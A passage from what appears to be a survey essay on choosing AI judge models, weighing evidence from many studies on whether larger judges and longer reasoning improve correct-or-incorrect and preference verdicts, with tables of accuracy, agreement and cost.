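Real values of a and b are available for two small models. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in a Crowd*, gave Qwen3-8B and Hunyuan-7B 6,828 multiple-choice science questions, once with the models' built-in thinking mode off and once with it on. Treating the answer without thinking as the first verdict gives these rates:

| | Qwen3-8B | Hunyuan-7B |
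|---|---|---|
| Right without thinking (p) | 86.4% | 70.1% |
| Right answers spoiled (a) | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| Wrong answers repaired (b) | 80.0% | 68.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +9.9 points | +13.0 points |

Both models gained many more right answers from thinking than they lost, but thinking turned more than a tenth of Hunyuan-7B's right answers wrong. If Hunyuan-7B gained and lost answers at the same rates on easier questions, thinking would lower its accuracy once more than 86 percent of its first answers were right. For Qwen3-8B, the threshold would be 98 percent. Models of nearly equal size can evidently have very different rates, so an evaluator can't assume that one model's rates apply to another. Some of the changes may be due to chance, because the two answers come from separate runs.

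*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) instead tracks answers within a single chain of reasoning. Across eight chains for each of 367 problems, 3.4 percent of chains were right early on and wrong at the end. That is close to the invented 3 percent above, but it is a share of all chains, not just those that were right early.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) report higher figures in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They tested five models on questions about images, made them commit to an answer after each line of reasoning, and counted cases in which a model was right at any point but wrong at the end. The rate was 11 percent on multiple-choice questions and 24 percent on free-form ones. This measure probably overstates the harm, because a model that wavers among a few options will sometimes land on the right one by luck, and a judge that wavers between two labels would nearly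 always land on the right one at some point.

The accuracy figures are a better guide to the net effect of reasoning. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, reasoning led the model VL-Rethinker to abandon a correct answer 7.1 percent of the time. But the model scored 83.6 percent with full reasoning and 82.4 percent with none, so reasoning corrected slightly more answers than it spoiled.

### When one comparison is enough

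There is a theoretical reason to expect short reasoning to suit narrow questions. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat answering as a choice among N possible answers, and reasoning as a way to split that choice into several smaller ones. The chance of error in each choice grows as a power of the number of options. Splitting a large choice therefore reduces the total error, but each extra step adds an error of its own. The best number of steps is

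$$n^* = \frac{2}{d}\ln N$$

where d is roughly the number of dimensions along which the model's internal representation of its input varies. With d = 2, a question with 1,000 possible answers is best split into about seven steps. For a two-way verdict the formula gives 0.7, which is less than one step, so the judge should answer directly.

However, the number of possible answers can be a poor guide to how much work a judgment takes. "Is this proof correct?" has two answers, but a judge may need to check forty lines to choose between them. The formula fits best when the judge has little to work out, such as when matching a short answer to a reference. Nadgir and colleagues' clearest support comes from small models trained on artificial tasks, and they say their tests on real language models don't prove that a best length exists.

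Tests with reference answers support the idea that one comparison can be enough. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) examines 14 "decision models", which return a verdict without writing out their reasoning. With a reference answer, eleven of them scored between 90.3 and 93.4 percent on the benchmark JudgeBench, statistically tied with Claude Opus and with GPT-5.6 using reasoning. One of the weaker models, Kev-4B, came close to Opus except on code. Code is a plausible exception because two correct programs can look very different, and a judge has to work out whether they do the same thing. On questions about following precise instructions, which often have no single right answer, Kev-4B scored 28 percent with a reference and 50 percent with a checklist.

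Without a reference answer, the judge has much more to do. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models such a judge as a solver that works out its own answer and checks whether the candidate agrees with it. In the paper's words, "to grade, one must first be able to answer". This account covers only questions with a single answer and no rubric, but many correct-or-incorrect judgments are of this kind. The judge still chooses between two labels, but doing so is as hard as answering the original question, so a larger model's extra ability should help most here.

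### What longer reasoning brings in

Zhao and colleagues examined the questions that the models got right without thinking and wrong with it, and sorted the errors into five kinds:

- The model analyses a minor point too closely and misses the main one.
- It applies a rule where the rule doesn't fit.
- It reasons to the right answer but then gives a different one.
- It relies on a false fact.
- It finds several readings of the question and fails to settle on the best.

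The first two were prominent in both models, and Hunyuan-7B also made many factual errors. Much of this fits the argument about outside knowledge, rereadings and doubts.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a clear example of a rereading in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* They asked models to label 2,010 routes through Python programs as valid, invalid, or valid until a division by zero. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 located the division by zero and explained it correctly. It then wrote a series of steps beginning "But wait", considered a condition that the program could no longer satisfy after the error, and changed its label to invalid.

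This was part of a wider pattern. Wang and colleagues compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts of the same size, both on labelling routes and on a different task, writing an input that would make a program follow a given route:

| Model | Labelling accuracy (%) | Input-writing accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, no reasoning | 53.7 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 36.2 | 64.4 |
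| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 82.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 29.1 | 65.0 |

Reasoning greatly improved results when the model had to construct an answer but worsened them when it had to choose a label. The labelling scores depend heavily on one label, since 72 percent of the routes end in a division by zero, but macro-F1 also fell in both pairs. In most of their errors, the reasoning models called the division-by-zero routes invalid. These errors stem partly from a disagreement about what "invalid" means, so a more exact prompt might have prevented many of them.

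DeepSeek-R1 was right on 46.8 percent of routes when it wrote fewer than 3,000 tokens, and on 26.5 percent when it wrote more. The decline persisted among routes that were similar in length and in difficulty for other models. This is still a correlation, and long reasoning can result from trouble with a problem as well as cause errors. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on mathematics problems collapsed in the longest tenth of its answers, but that length made almost no difference for QwQ and Qwen3. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that one sign of unproductive reasoning was over four times as common in wrong answers as in right ones, but this is also a correlation.

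An experiment that sets the length of the reasoning is more convincing. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed simple tasks in which longer reasoning might do harm. One prompt begins with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", adds up to five irrelevant puzzle statements or snippets of code, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. In one setup, the researchers requested a particular amount of reasoning. In the other, they let the model choose, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length.

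Longer reasoning can cause errors on trivial questions, but how much depends on the model. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to 85–90 percent when the distractors were puzzles and to about 80 percent when they were code. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped from 70 to 30 percent on questions with five puzzle distractors, but only when it set its own reasoning length. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and became more accurate at higher reasoning settings when the distractors were code.

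Gema and colleagues built these tasks to produce failures, and they found that long reasoning did no harm on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks. Still, a judge's prompt can contain a page of mostly irrelevant working, which makes it more like the fruit question than a simple arithmetic problem. When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades in another task, it relied less on hours of study and more on sleep and stress as its reasoning grew longer. Adding worked examples to the prompt largely prevented this. A reference answer might help a judge in a similar way, although the researchers didn't test judging.

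A wrong candidate answer can also mislead a judge. Zhao and colleagues added false statements to their science questions. With one false statement, thinking improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 3 to 4 points, down from 9.9. With two, thinking made Hunyuan-7B about a point less accurate. But when the prompt contained one helpful and one misleading statement, thinking improved accuracy by 7.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 8.9 for Hunyuan-7B. This mixed prompt is the closest match to a judge that sees a correct reference beside a wrong answer.

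A judge's outside knowledge can override a stated criterion. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that many judges then graded unreliably because they relied on what they already knew. Common changes to the prompt didn't fix this. The result doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the problem, which matters mainly when a reference is mistaken, out of date or fictional. When the reference is accurate, a knowledgeable judge's own answer will usually agree with it.

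Doubts may be worse when the criterion is vague. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that detect early on that a question lacks necessary information, then cycle through guesses about what the user meant. An evaluator can avoid some of this by stating what the judge should do when the answer or the criterion is incomplete.

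### Size and reasoning length are separate

The weakest premise is that larger models reason at greater length. On hard problems, smaller models often write more. In *OckBench* (2025), Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens and solved 21.5 percent of problems, while the 397-billion-parameter model in the same family averaged 26,200 tokens and solved 67.5 percent. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found the same pattern among much smaller models on mathematics, where a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 8,723 tokens and one with 4 billion averaged 6,155. In *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (2026), the larger model also generally gave shorter answers to mathematics problems.

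Length also varies widely among the most capable models. On the hardest questions in *ThermoQA* (2026), a thermodynamics benchmark, Claude Opus used up to 53,000 tokens per question, while Gemini and Grok 4 used fewer than 3,000. Their accuracy differed by only about six points. Training and settings seem to affect length more than model size does.

Small models may write so much on hard problems because they can't find the answer. On an easy comparison, the difference in length could shrink or reverse. None of these studies measured how long judges reason, but they do show that we can't assume a large judge will write more.

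Researchers can vary the length of reasoning while holding model size fixed, as Wang and colleagues did with pairs of models and Laddha and colleagues did by comparing Phi-4 with Phi-4-Reasoning. They can also vary size among models that don't reason at length. On Wang and colleagues' labelling task, Gemma 3 did better with 12 billion parameters than with 27 billion (macro-F1 of 55.7 and 32.4), while Qwen3 did better with 235 billion than with 30 billion (58.9 and 38.4). Size had no consistent effect, and long reasoning can't explain why the larger Gemma did worse.

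Gema and colleagues provide another reason to distinguish the effects of model size from those of reasoning length. They tested reasoning models on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a collection of problems on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. Longer reasoning caused little decline on these tasks, so the larger models seem to have failed on them for a different reason than the one that makes long reasoning fail.

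### What a length limit does to the gap

Some larger models appear to do worse because they write too much. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. Models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion on 115 problems and lost to them on 715. On the 115 problems where the smaller models won, they wrote an average of 127 tokens, compared with 202 for the larger models.

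Hakim then ran three small models and four larger ones on the 115 problems with and without a length limit, which was 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. Under the limit, the larger models' accuracy rose from 40.2 to 66.5 percent and the small models' fell from 84.4 to 81.3 percent. The small models' lead shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8, but the effect varied by benchmark:

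| Benchmark | Small models' lead without a limit (points) | With a limit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 13.1 | −7.7 |

The larger models took the lead on two benchmarks, but some of the improvement probably has nothing to do with length. Hakim chose these problems because the larger models had done badly on them, so almost any new prompt would have tended to raise their scores. Testing a new prompt without a length limit would have shown how much of the improvement was unrelated to length. Hakim also chose the larger models partly for their tendency to overthink, and treats the two-thirds reduction in the gap as an upper bound.

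Three of the four larger models have between 32 and 70 billion parameters, which makes them medium-sized. The experiment therefore mostly compares very small models with medium-sized ones. The fourth, Llama-3.1-405B, improved from 41.5 to 67.2 percent under the limit.

BoolQ is the benchmark most like a constrained judgment, since the model reads a text and chooses one of two answers. It also had the highest share of problems on which small models beat larger ones, at 11.3 percent, but the length limit didn't narrow the gap. Hakim suggests that these questions require the model to combine information from several sentences, so cutting the answer short removes useful reasoning. If so, a judge that has to check a long answer against a criterion may need some space to reason, even if the verdict is a single word.

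### The case for the larger judge

A larger model should make fewer errors in its first verdict when the judgment needs knowledge or problem-solving. It may also apply a complicated criterion better. *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026) attributes much of larger models' advantage on reasoning benchmarks to reasoning guided by a problem's constraints. A judge needs similar reasoning when its prompt requires it to accept equivalent answers but fail any response with a critical error.

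Larger models also seem to gain more from reasoning. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models trained to judge code, found that written-out reasoning helped larger models more. In terms of the simple model, reasoning corrected more of their wrong verdicts, overturned fewer of their right ones, or both. *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026) compared models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on questions about images. Longer output improved the largest model but had mixed effects on the others, and small models that reasoned at length still did worse than larger ones that answered briefly. All three models are below the medium range, so the trend may not continue among judges of 30 or 300 billion parameters.

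If a length limit restores a large judge's lead, shortening its answers is a better remedy than switching to a smaller model. Nadgir and colleagues' theory supports this, because it predicts that the best length of reasoning shrinks as models become more capable. An evaluator whose large judge does worse than a medium-sized one should run both with reasoning off, or at the lowest setting available, before replacing the large one. If the large judge still does worse, its long reasoning was not the main problem.

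## Experiments that vary the size of the judge

In 2024 the evidence favoured large judges even on easy material. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested thirteen judges on short factual answers, and only the largest came close to the level of agreement between people. Marking such answers is among the narrowest tasks a judge can be given, so if medium-sized judges did it badly, there was little reason to trust them with other tasks. Long or complicated prompts also made the judges less accurate.

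Researchers have since repeated the comparison with newer models. Some compare current models from several developers, which shows how the models available to evaluators perform, but these models differ in training and age as well as size. Others compare several sizes within one model family, which comes closer to isolating the effect of size. Many of these experiments, however, have the judge choose between chatbot replies, which is not a constrained task.

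### Ten recent models on correct-or-incorrect verdicts

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's correct-or-incorrect task is constrained and compares models from several developers. The 600 questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that covers many subjects, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers. Each of the ten models used three prompts, from a minimal instruction to long rules with 14 worked examples, and two levels of reasoning effort. The accuracy of the resulting 60 judge designs ranged from 92.7 to 98.3 percent. Averaging the six designs for each model gives:

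| Model | Accuracy, all 600 items (%) | Accuracy, 47 ambiguous items (%) | Leniency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120b | 97.9 | 81.4 | 43 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.4 | 68.8 | 77 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97.1 | 70.2 | 63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 63.5 | 69 |
| GLM-5.3 | 96.7 | 62.3 | 87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4 | 72.5 | 44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.3 | 67.4 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.3 | 59.8 | 79 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6 | 64.3 | 41 |
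| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1 | 33.7 | 97 |

Leniency is the share of a judge's errors that pass a wrong answer, as opposed to failing a right one.

Price hardly predicts accuracy here. Claude Haiku 4.5 costs half as much as Claude Sonnet 5, and each made 133 errors in about 3,600 verdicts. Qwen 3.8 27B, the only model with a published size between 14 and 70 billion parameters, came third. With 600 items, a score of 97 percent has a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way, so the order of most of the ten models means little. Only GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash were significantly less accurate than the average. Both belong to the middle or cheaper tiers, so choosing a lower tier can still reduce accuracy.

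The 47 ambiguous items are those on which fewer than 90 percent of the designs agreed. On these items, Haiku scored 67.4 percent to Sonnet's 59.8, and Qwen scored 70.2 percent to GPT-5.5's 63.5. Each gap is about three items per run, too few to show that the cheaper models are better. Still, if the expensive models were worth their price on difficult cases, one would expect them to score higher on these items.

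People labelled only those 47 items. The other labels came from the judges' own consensus, so a judge that spotted an error the others missed would have been marked wrong. That could hide an advantage of the strongest models. The effect on the ranking is probably small, because 1,004 of the 1,267 recorded errors fell on the items that people labelled.

Leniency varied much more than accuracy, and it didn't follow price either. In an average run, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed about 35 wrong answers and failed one right one. As the only judge, it would have raised the tested system's score by about 5.6 points. GPT-5.6 Terra failed more right answers than it passed wrong ones and would have lowered the score by about 0.8 points. The two judges differ by 1.5 points in accuracy, but their scores for the same system would differ by more than six points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini 3.7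 Flash may favour answers from another Google model. Every answer came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the data can't separate that explanation from general leniency.

The ranking also depends on the prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most accurate model under the minimal prompt, at 98.1 percent, but second to last under the longest one, at 93.7 percent. Qwen 3.8 27B and Claude Haiku 4.5 each varied by less than half a percentage point across prompts. Some of DeepSeek's apparent errors may reflect different definitions of a correct verdict, because the longest prompt contains the strict rule about critical errors in the working, while the consensus labels pool the verdicts from all three prompts.

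In the two rating tasks, where 10 or 15 people rated every sentence, no model was consistently best. Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined three prompts with four numerical scales, and across those twelve combinations five models ranked first for sentiment and six for toxicity. GLM-5.3 ranked first for toxicity in four combinations and ninth in two others. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three for sentiment on seven-point scales but eighth to tenth on a scale from 0 to 100. A small change of format can therefore overturn a ranking based on a single prompt and scale.

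These results don't isolate the effect of size, because the ten models come from seven developers, and even the two Claude models belong to different generations. Haiku 4.5 is both older and cheaper than Sonnet 5, which makes their tie more surprising, but a tie between two models can't show how much a given increase in size would improve accuracy.

### Preference tests within one family

Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, gave six sizes of Qwen2.5 the same prompt. Each judge compared pairs of chatbot answers, and the researchers checked its choices against people's votes on 6,500 pairs. The six models come from one developer and one generation, so size is the main difference between them. They also measured how well each judge's ranking of 26 systems correlated with a ranking from human votes:

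| Parameters | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people's votes | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Correlation with the human ranking | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Random guessing would agree with people about 33 percent of the time, since a tie is also a possible verdict. Always choosing the longer answer would agree 42 percent of the time, and no judge below 7 billion parameters did better than that. The 72-billion-parameter model's individual verdicts were slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model's, but the two ranked systems equally well. Averaging many verdicts removes much of their random error, so a small disadvantage on single items can disappear from a leaderboard.

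Using the same prompt for every judge can also distort a comparison of sizes. Salinas and colleagues tried 80 prompts on seven models and checked whether the same prompts worked well for each. The results for Qwen2.5 72B correlated at 0.94 with those for Llama 3.1 70B, but at only 0.65 with those for Qwen2.5 7B. Small models performed poorly with complicated output formats, and a worked example helped large models but hurt small ones. A prompt developed on a large judge may therefore understate how well a small one can perform.

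The researchers then searched 4,480 combinations of model, prompt and settings for the best judge in each size class. With suitable prompts, the best large judge (up to 72 billion parameters) and the best medium-sized one (up to 32 billion) performed about equally well. The large judge agreed with new votes slightly more often (0.49 against 0.47), while the medium-sized judge did better on a second preference test (0.78 against 0.76) and at ranking 20 systems (0.93 against 0.86). The ranking scores have standard errors of 0.05 and 0.09, so that lead could easily be chance.

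Size also affects how easily irrelevant features sway a judge. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a test called JudgeBiasBench from pairs of answers that people had already ranked. They altered each pair or its presentation in a misleading way, for example by adding an invented citation to the worse answer or telling the judge that most people preferred it. Their measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

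$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{verdicts right before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts right before the change}}$$

In one experiment, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters received the same training, which separates the effect of size from the effects of model generation and training method. Larger models were more accurate, with and without the misleading features. They were also less sensitive to bias among judges that write out a verdict, while judges that produce only a numerical score had low sensitivity at every size. The largest model tested was at the bottom of the medium range, so the experiment compares small models with medium ones but not medium models with larger ones.

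Training sharply reduced a small judge's bias without changing its size. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B changed 26.9 percent of its correct verdicts when Zhou and colleagues introduced a misleading feature. After training on examples of the same kinds of bias, it changed 10.8 percent, about as few as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (10.2) and DeepSeek-R1 (11.8), which the researchers did not train. But its accuracy at picking the answer people preferred in the original pairs stayed at 72 percent, while the two larger models scored 84 and 83.

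Newer models show a similar improvement with size. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5 models choose between two answers to the same query in 11,765 test pairs. The 4, 9 and 27 billion parameter models matched the reference labels 63.8, 66.7 and 70.8 percent of the time, respectively. Those labels mix human preferences, AI preferences and benchmark answers, so they are a weaker standard than the human votes in Salinas and colleagues' test.

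Fine-tuning on about 35,000 labelled pairs raised the three scores to 72.9, 73.5 and 75.7 percent. The gap between the smallest and largest model shrank from 7.0 points to 2.7, and the tuned 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than the untuned 27-billion-parameter one. With that many labels, training can therefore make up for much of the difference in size, at least on material like the training data. The gain may not carry over to other material. When Salinas and colleagues tested JudgeLM-7B, an older model fine-tuned for judging, it agreed with people no more often than the rule of picking the longer answer did.

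Cao and colleagues also asked 21 judges, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, narrower questions about pairs of answers, such as which one was more specific. Even when two judges chose different overall winners, they agreed 85.9 percent of the time on which answer had more of a given quality. That figure excludes verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places. It also excludes the Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, because the order of the answers heavily influenced their verdicts.

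This suggests that very different judges disagree less when the question is narrower, though correctness is an important exception. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5 percent of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 66.0 percent of the time on which had the more correct final result. The judges had no reference answer, so they had to work out for themselves which result was right.

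### Where OSWorld-Pro finds a benefit from size

A constrained judgment can also require a lot of reading. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on records of AI agents operating a computer, some with hundreds of screenshots. For every step, the judge had to identify the agent's subgoal and decide whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress towards it, and whether the step completed it. Trained annotators labelled 305 tasks, and a reviewer labelled each one independently before the two compared their labels. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.85 for feasibility to 0.99 for the choice of subgoal, so the gold-standard labels are unusually reliable.

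The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, the small, middle and large models of one OpenAI generation. These are their macro-F1 scores at the highest reasoning setting, with the cost of judging the whole set:

| | Luna | Terra | Sol | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step targets | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Whether the step completes it | 93.3 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 52.8 | 69.2 | 74.7 | 94.1 |
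| Whether the subgoal is feasible | 58.9 | 62.0 | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Average | 75.7 | 80.9 | 82.0 | 95.4 |
| Cost | $15.45 | $155.04 | $249.60 | |

On average, moving from Luna to Terra adds 5.2 points and multiplies the cost by ten. Moving from Terra to Sol adds another 1.1 points and costs 60 percent more. Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefit of size levels off.

Size helps much more on some questions than on others, which the average does not show. All three models identify the targeted subgoal almost as well as people do, and Luna is within two points of the others on completion. Nearly all the benefit of size comes from the question about progress, on which Sol beats Luna by 22 points. This is also one of the vaguer questions. If a step adds a feature to a program but introduces a bug, a judge could defend either answer. The feasibility question is about as hard, but Sol does no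 better on it than Terra, and both score about 30 points below people. The models call too many subgoals feasible, even though a feasible subgoal can look impossible until the agent opens the right menu.

The levelling off also depends on the reasoning setting. At the "high" setting, two steps below the maximum, the averages are 72.9 for Luna, 77.1 for Terra and 81.5 for Sol, so the second increase in size adds about as much as the first. With reasoning turned off, Terra scores higher than Sol, 77.2 to 74.8. An evaluator can sometimes get better results by paying for more reasoning instead of a bigger model. Terra at its highest setting scored 80.9 for $155, while Sol at its medium setting scored 80.1 for $199.

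OSWorld-Pro compares models from the same developer and generation, but OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes or say how their training differed. Wang and colleagues also used Luna for their early experiments on prompt design, which may have favoured Luna in the comparison. They couldn't repeat the comparison with another model family, because the Claude, Gemini and open models they tried couldn't accept so many images in one request.

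### When larger models supply the labels

The steepest effect of size comes from a study of customer calls. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) compared models on data from Dialpad, a call-centre software company. Clef and OpenJev, two families of decision models, which don't write out any reasoning, both have versions with 27 and 9 billion parameters. On the judging tasks, the 27-billion versions had average agreement of 0.45 and 0.43 with a reference judge, GPT-6.1-Sol. The 9-billion versions scored 0.18 and 0.14, and two models with 4 billion parameters scored 0.10 and 0.05.

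Those averages combine several kinds of judgment, and the study also includes yes-or-no questions that Laskar and colleagues classify separately. Setting the results side by side gives a more useful picture:

| Task | OpenJev 9B | OpenJev 27B | Clef 9B | Clef 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the call meet a quality standard? (% correct) | 82.0 | 87.3 | 81.1 | 87.5 |
| Did the agent carry out a required step? (% correct) | 84.0 | 86.6 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
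| Did an AI agent handle the case properly? (agreement) | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Ratings of AI-written summaries and action items (agreement) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Preferences between two such texts (agreement) | −0.02 | 0.25 | −0.07 | 0.19 |

The judgments in the top two rows are constrained, but the models grade a human agent's call instead of an AI system's output. Here the smaller models lose between 1 and 6 points. The third row combines verdicts, such as whether the AI agent completed the task, with five ratings from 1 to 5, and the smaller models do noticeably worse. On preferences between two texts, their agreement with the reference judge is no better than chance.

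The top two rows use the dataset's own gold labels. The other three use verdicts from GPT-6.1-Sol, so their scores measure agreement with a larger model rather than accuracy. GPT-6.1-Sol may not always be the better judge, since in JHealthBench-L it agreed with the physicians' labels less than any other candidate did, including Qwen3.8-27B. When a smaller judge disagrees with it, the smaller judge may sometimes be right. Large models may also share habits and errors that smaller ones lack, which would raise the larger candidates' scores without making them more accurate.

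Laskar and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reference, and the ranking of the 22 judges barely changed. This makes it unlikely that GPT-6.1-Sol, the other reference, simply favoured models from its own developer, but the two references could still share errors. Flawed references can't easily explain the results of the 9-billion-parameter models on preferences, though. Their agreement with both references was close to zero, and two judges that both tracked quality reasonably well would agree more than that. The small judges' poor performance on open-ended tasks is probably real, but the study can't show how far a 27-billion-parameter judge falls short of a larger one.

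The ordinary language models in the study show the same pattern. Qwen-3.5-9B had an agreement of 0.53 with GPT-6.1-Sol on the AI agent's cases, but only 0.07 on ratings of generated text and 0.05 on preferences. Qwen-3.8-27B had agreements of 0.69, 0.45 and 0.42. The two models are from different generations, so age accounts for some of the gap. The cheap commercial models Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-5.6-Luna were the best judges overall by this measure, ahead of all the open models.

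### Where the gains level off

Three of the same Qwen2.5 models appear in both Salinas and colleagues' preference test and Judge's Verdict, the Nvidia test in which judges compared answers with a reference. This makes it possible to see how the benefit of size changes with the task while the models stay the same:

| Qwen2.5 judge | 7B | 32B | 72B | Share of the gain achieved by 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
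| Answers compared with a reference (kappa) | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 87% |
| Preferences between chatbot answers (agreement) | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.50 | about 60% |

If every doubling of size brought the same improvement, the 32-billion-parameter model would achieve about 65 percent of the total gain. The preference scores are close to that, so they show no sign of levelling off below 72 billion parameters. When the judge has a reference answer, most of the gain comes by 32 billion, and the next doubling adds little. The two studies used different prompts and measures, and the 60 percent figure is approximate because of rounding, but one would expect this contrast if a constrained task is only difficult enough to benefit from a limited increase in model size.

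The size below which judges are too weak to use also depends on the task. Models with 9 billion parameters answered Dialpad's yes-or-no questions almost as well as models three times their size, but were close to useless for choosing the better summary. Even with a reference answer, a small model can judge poorly, as Qwen2.5-7B did with its low kappa. But the most accurate of Laddha and colleagues' 16 judges at correct-or-incorrect verdicts had 14 billion parameters. Small models can be good enough for a narrow task, but they vary so much that an evaluator has to test the particular model.

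The main exceptions for medium-sized judges are questions that require more than a comparison. In Wang and colleagues' agent records, Sol's lead over Terra came from deciding whether a step had made progress, even though the answer was only yes or no. But in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test, the more expensive models had no clear advantage on the difficult questions, because the reference answer had removed most of the difficulty. Whether a larger judge helps therefore depends on how much the judge has to work out before choosing an answer.

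Any threshold in billions of parameters will also go out of date. On Dialpad's two sets of yes-or-no questions, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters scored 73.0 and 74.7 percent, while a Gemma 4 model that Laskar and colleagues list at 5 billion scored 78.2 and 79.7. The newer generation therefore scored about five points higher at nearly the same size, which is as much as OpenJev and Clef gained on the quality questions by going from 9 to 27 billion parameters. Thakur and colleagues' 2024 result may have been right about the models of its time and still be of little use for judging which sizes are adequate now.

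## Experiments that vary how much the judge reasons

An early source for the idea that large judges overthink is a test of GPT-4 on short factual answers. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, gave GPT-4 and three cheaper models a question, a reference answer and a system's answer, and asked whether the system's answer was correct. Annotators at Cohere, the company that makes Command R, decided whether each answer contained the reference. These are the judges' kappas with the annotators on three sets of questions:

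| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that looks for the reference text | 0.651 | 0.827 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R (35B) | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three cheaper models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

GPT-4 was the most capable of the four models, but on Natural Questions it agreed with people less than a simple text search did. The gap was smaller on TriviaQA, and on HotpotQA GPT-4 beat Command R and roughly tied with GPT-3.5. In the same year, Thakur and colleagues found that only the largest judges came close to human agreement on similar tasks, so the prompt or the dataset probably contributed to GPT-4's poor result.

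The panel, which decided by majority vote, did best on two of the three sets, but Haiku alone came within 0.014 of it on both and beat it on HotpotQA. Most of the advantage over GPT-4 therefore came from the choice of models, not the voting. Voting did more to reduce favouritism. On questions that need several searches, the judges tended to overrate their own answers most, and the panel's errors varied less from one tested system to another (a standard deviation of 2.2 points, against 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone). All three models together cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo.

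Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was reasoning too much and bringing in background knowledge when it only had to match two answers. They tried several prompts on Natural Questions. GPT-4's kappa was 0.518 without worked examples and 0.627 with them. Changing the instruction line or the format of the examples gave kappas between 0.561 and 0.637. Telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" or worry about whether answers were true in the outside world gave 0.725, about the same as GPT-3.5 with the standard prompt.

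That improvement fits the over-reasoning explanation but doesn't establish it, because the new instruction both called for less thought and clarified the criterion. The annotators had considered only whether an answer contained the reference. If GPT-4 was also checking answers against its own knowledge, it was applying a different standard, which it could have done without reasoning at length. Worked examples, which also show what counts as correct, raised kappa by slightly more (0.109) than the instruction did (0.098).

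None of these prompts limited how much GPT-4 could write. Instructions also don't reliably shorten reasoning, since Hu and colleagues cite studies in which models kept reasoning after being told to answer directly. The same instruction hardly changed Haiku's agreement with people, slightly lowered Command R's and severely lowered GPT-3.5's, so an evaluator should test it on the particular judge before using it.

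### Ten tokens or 8,192

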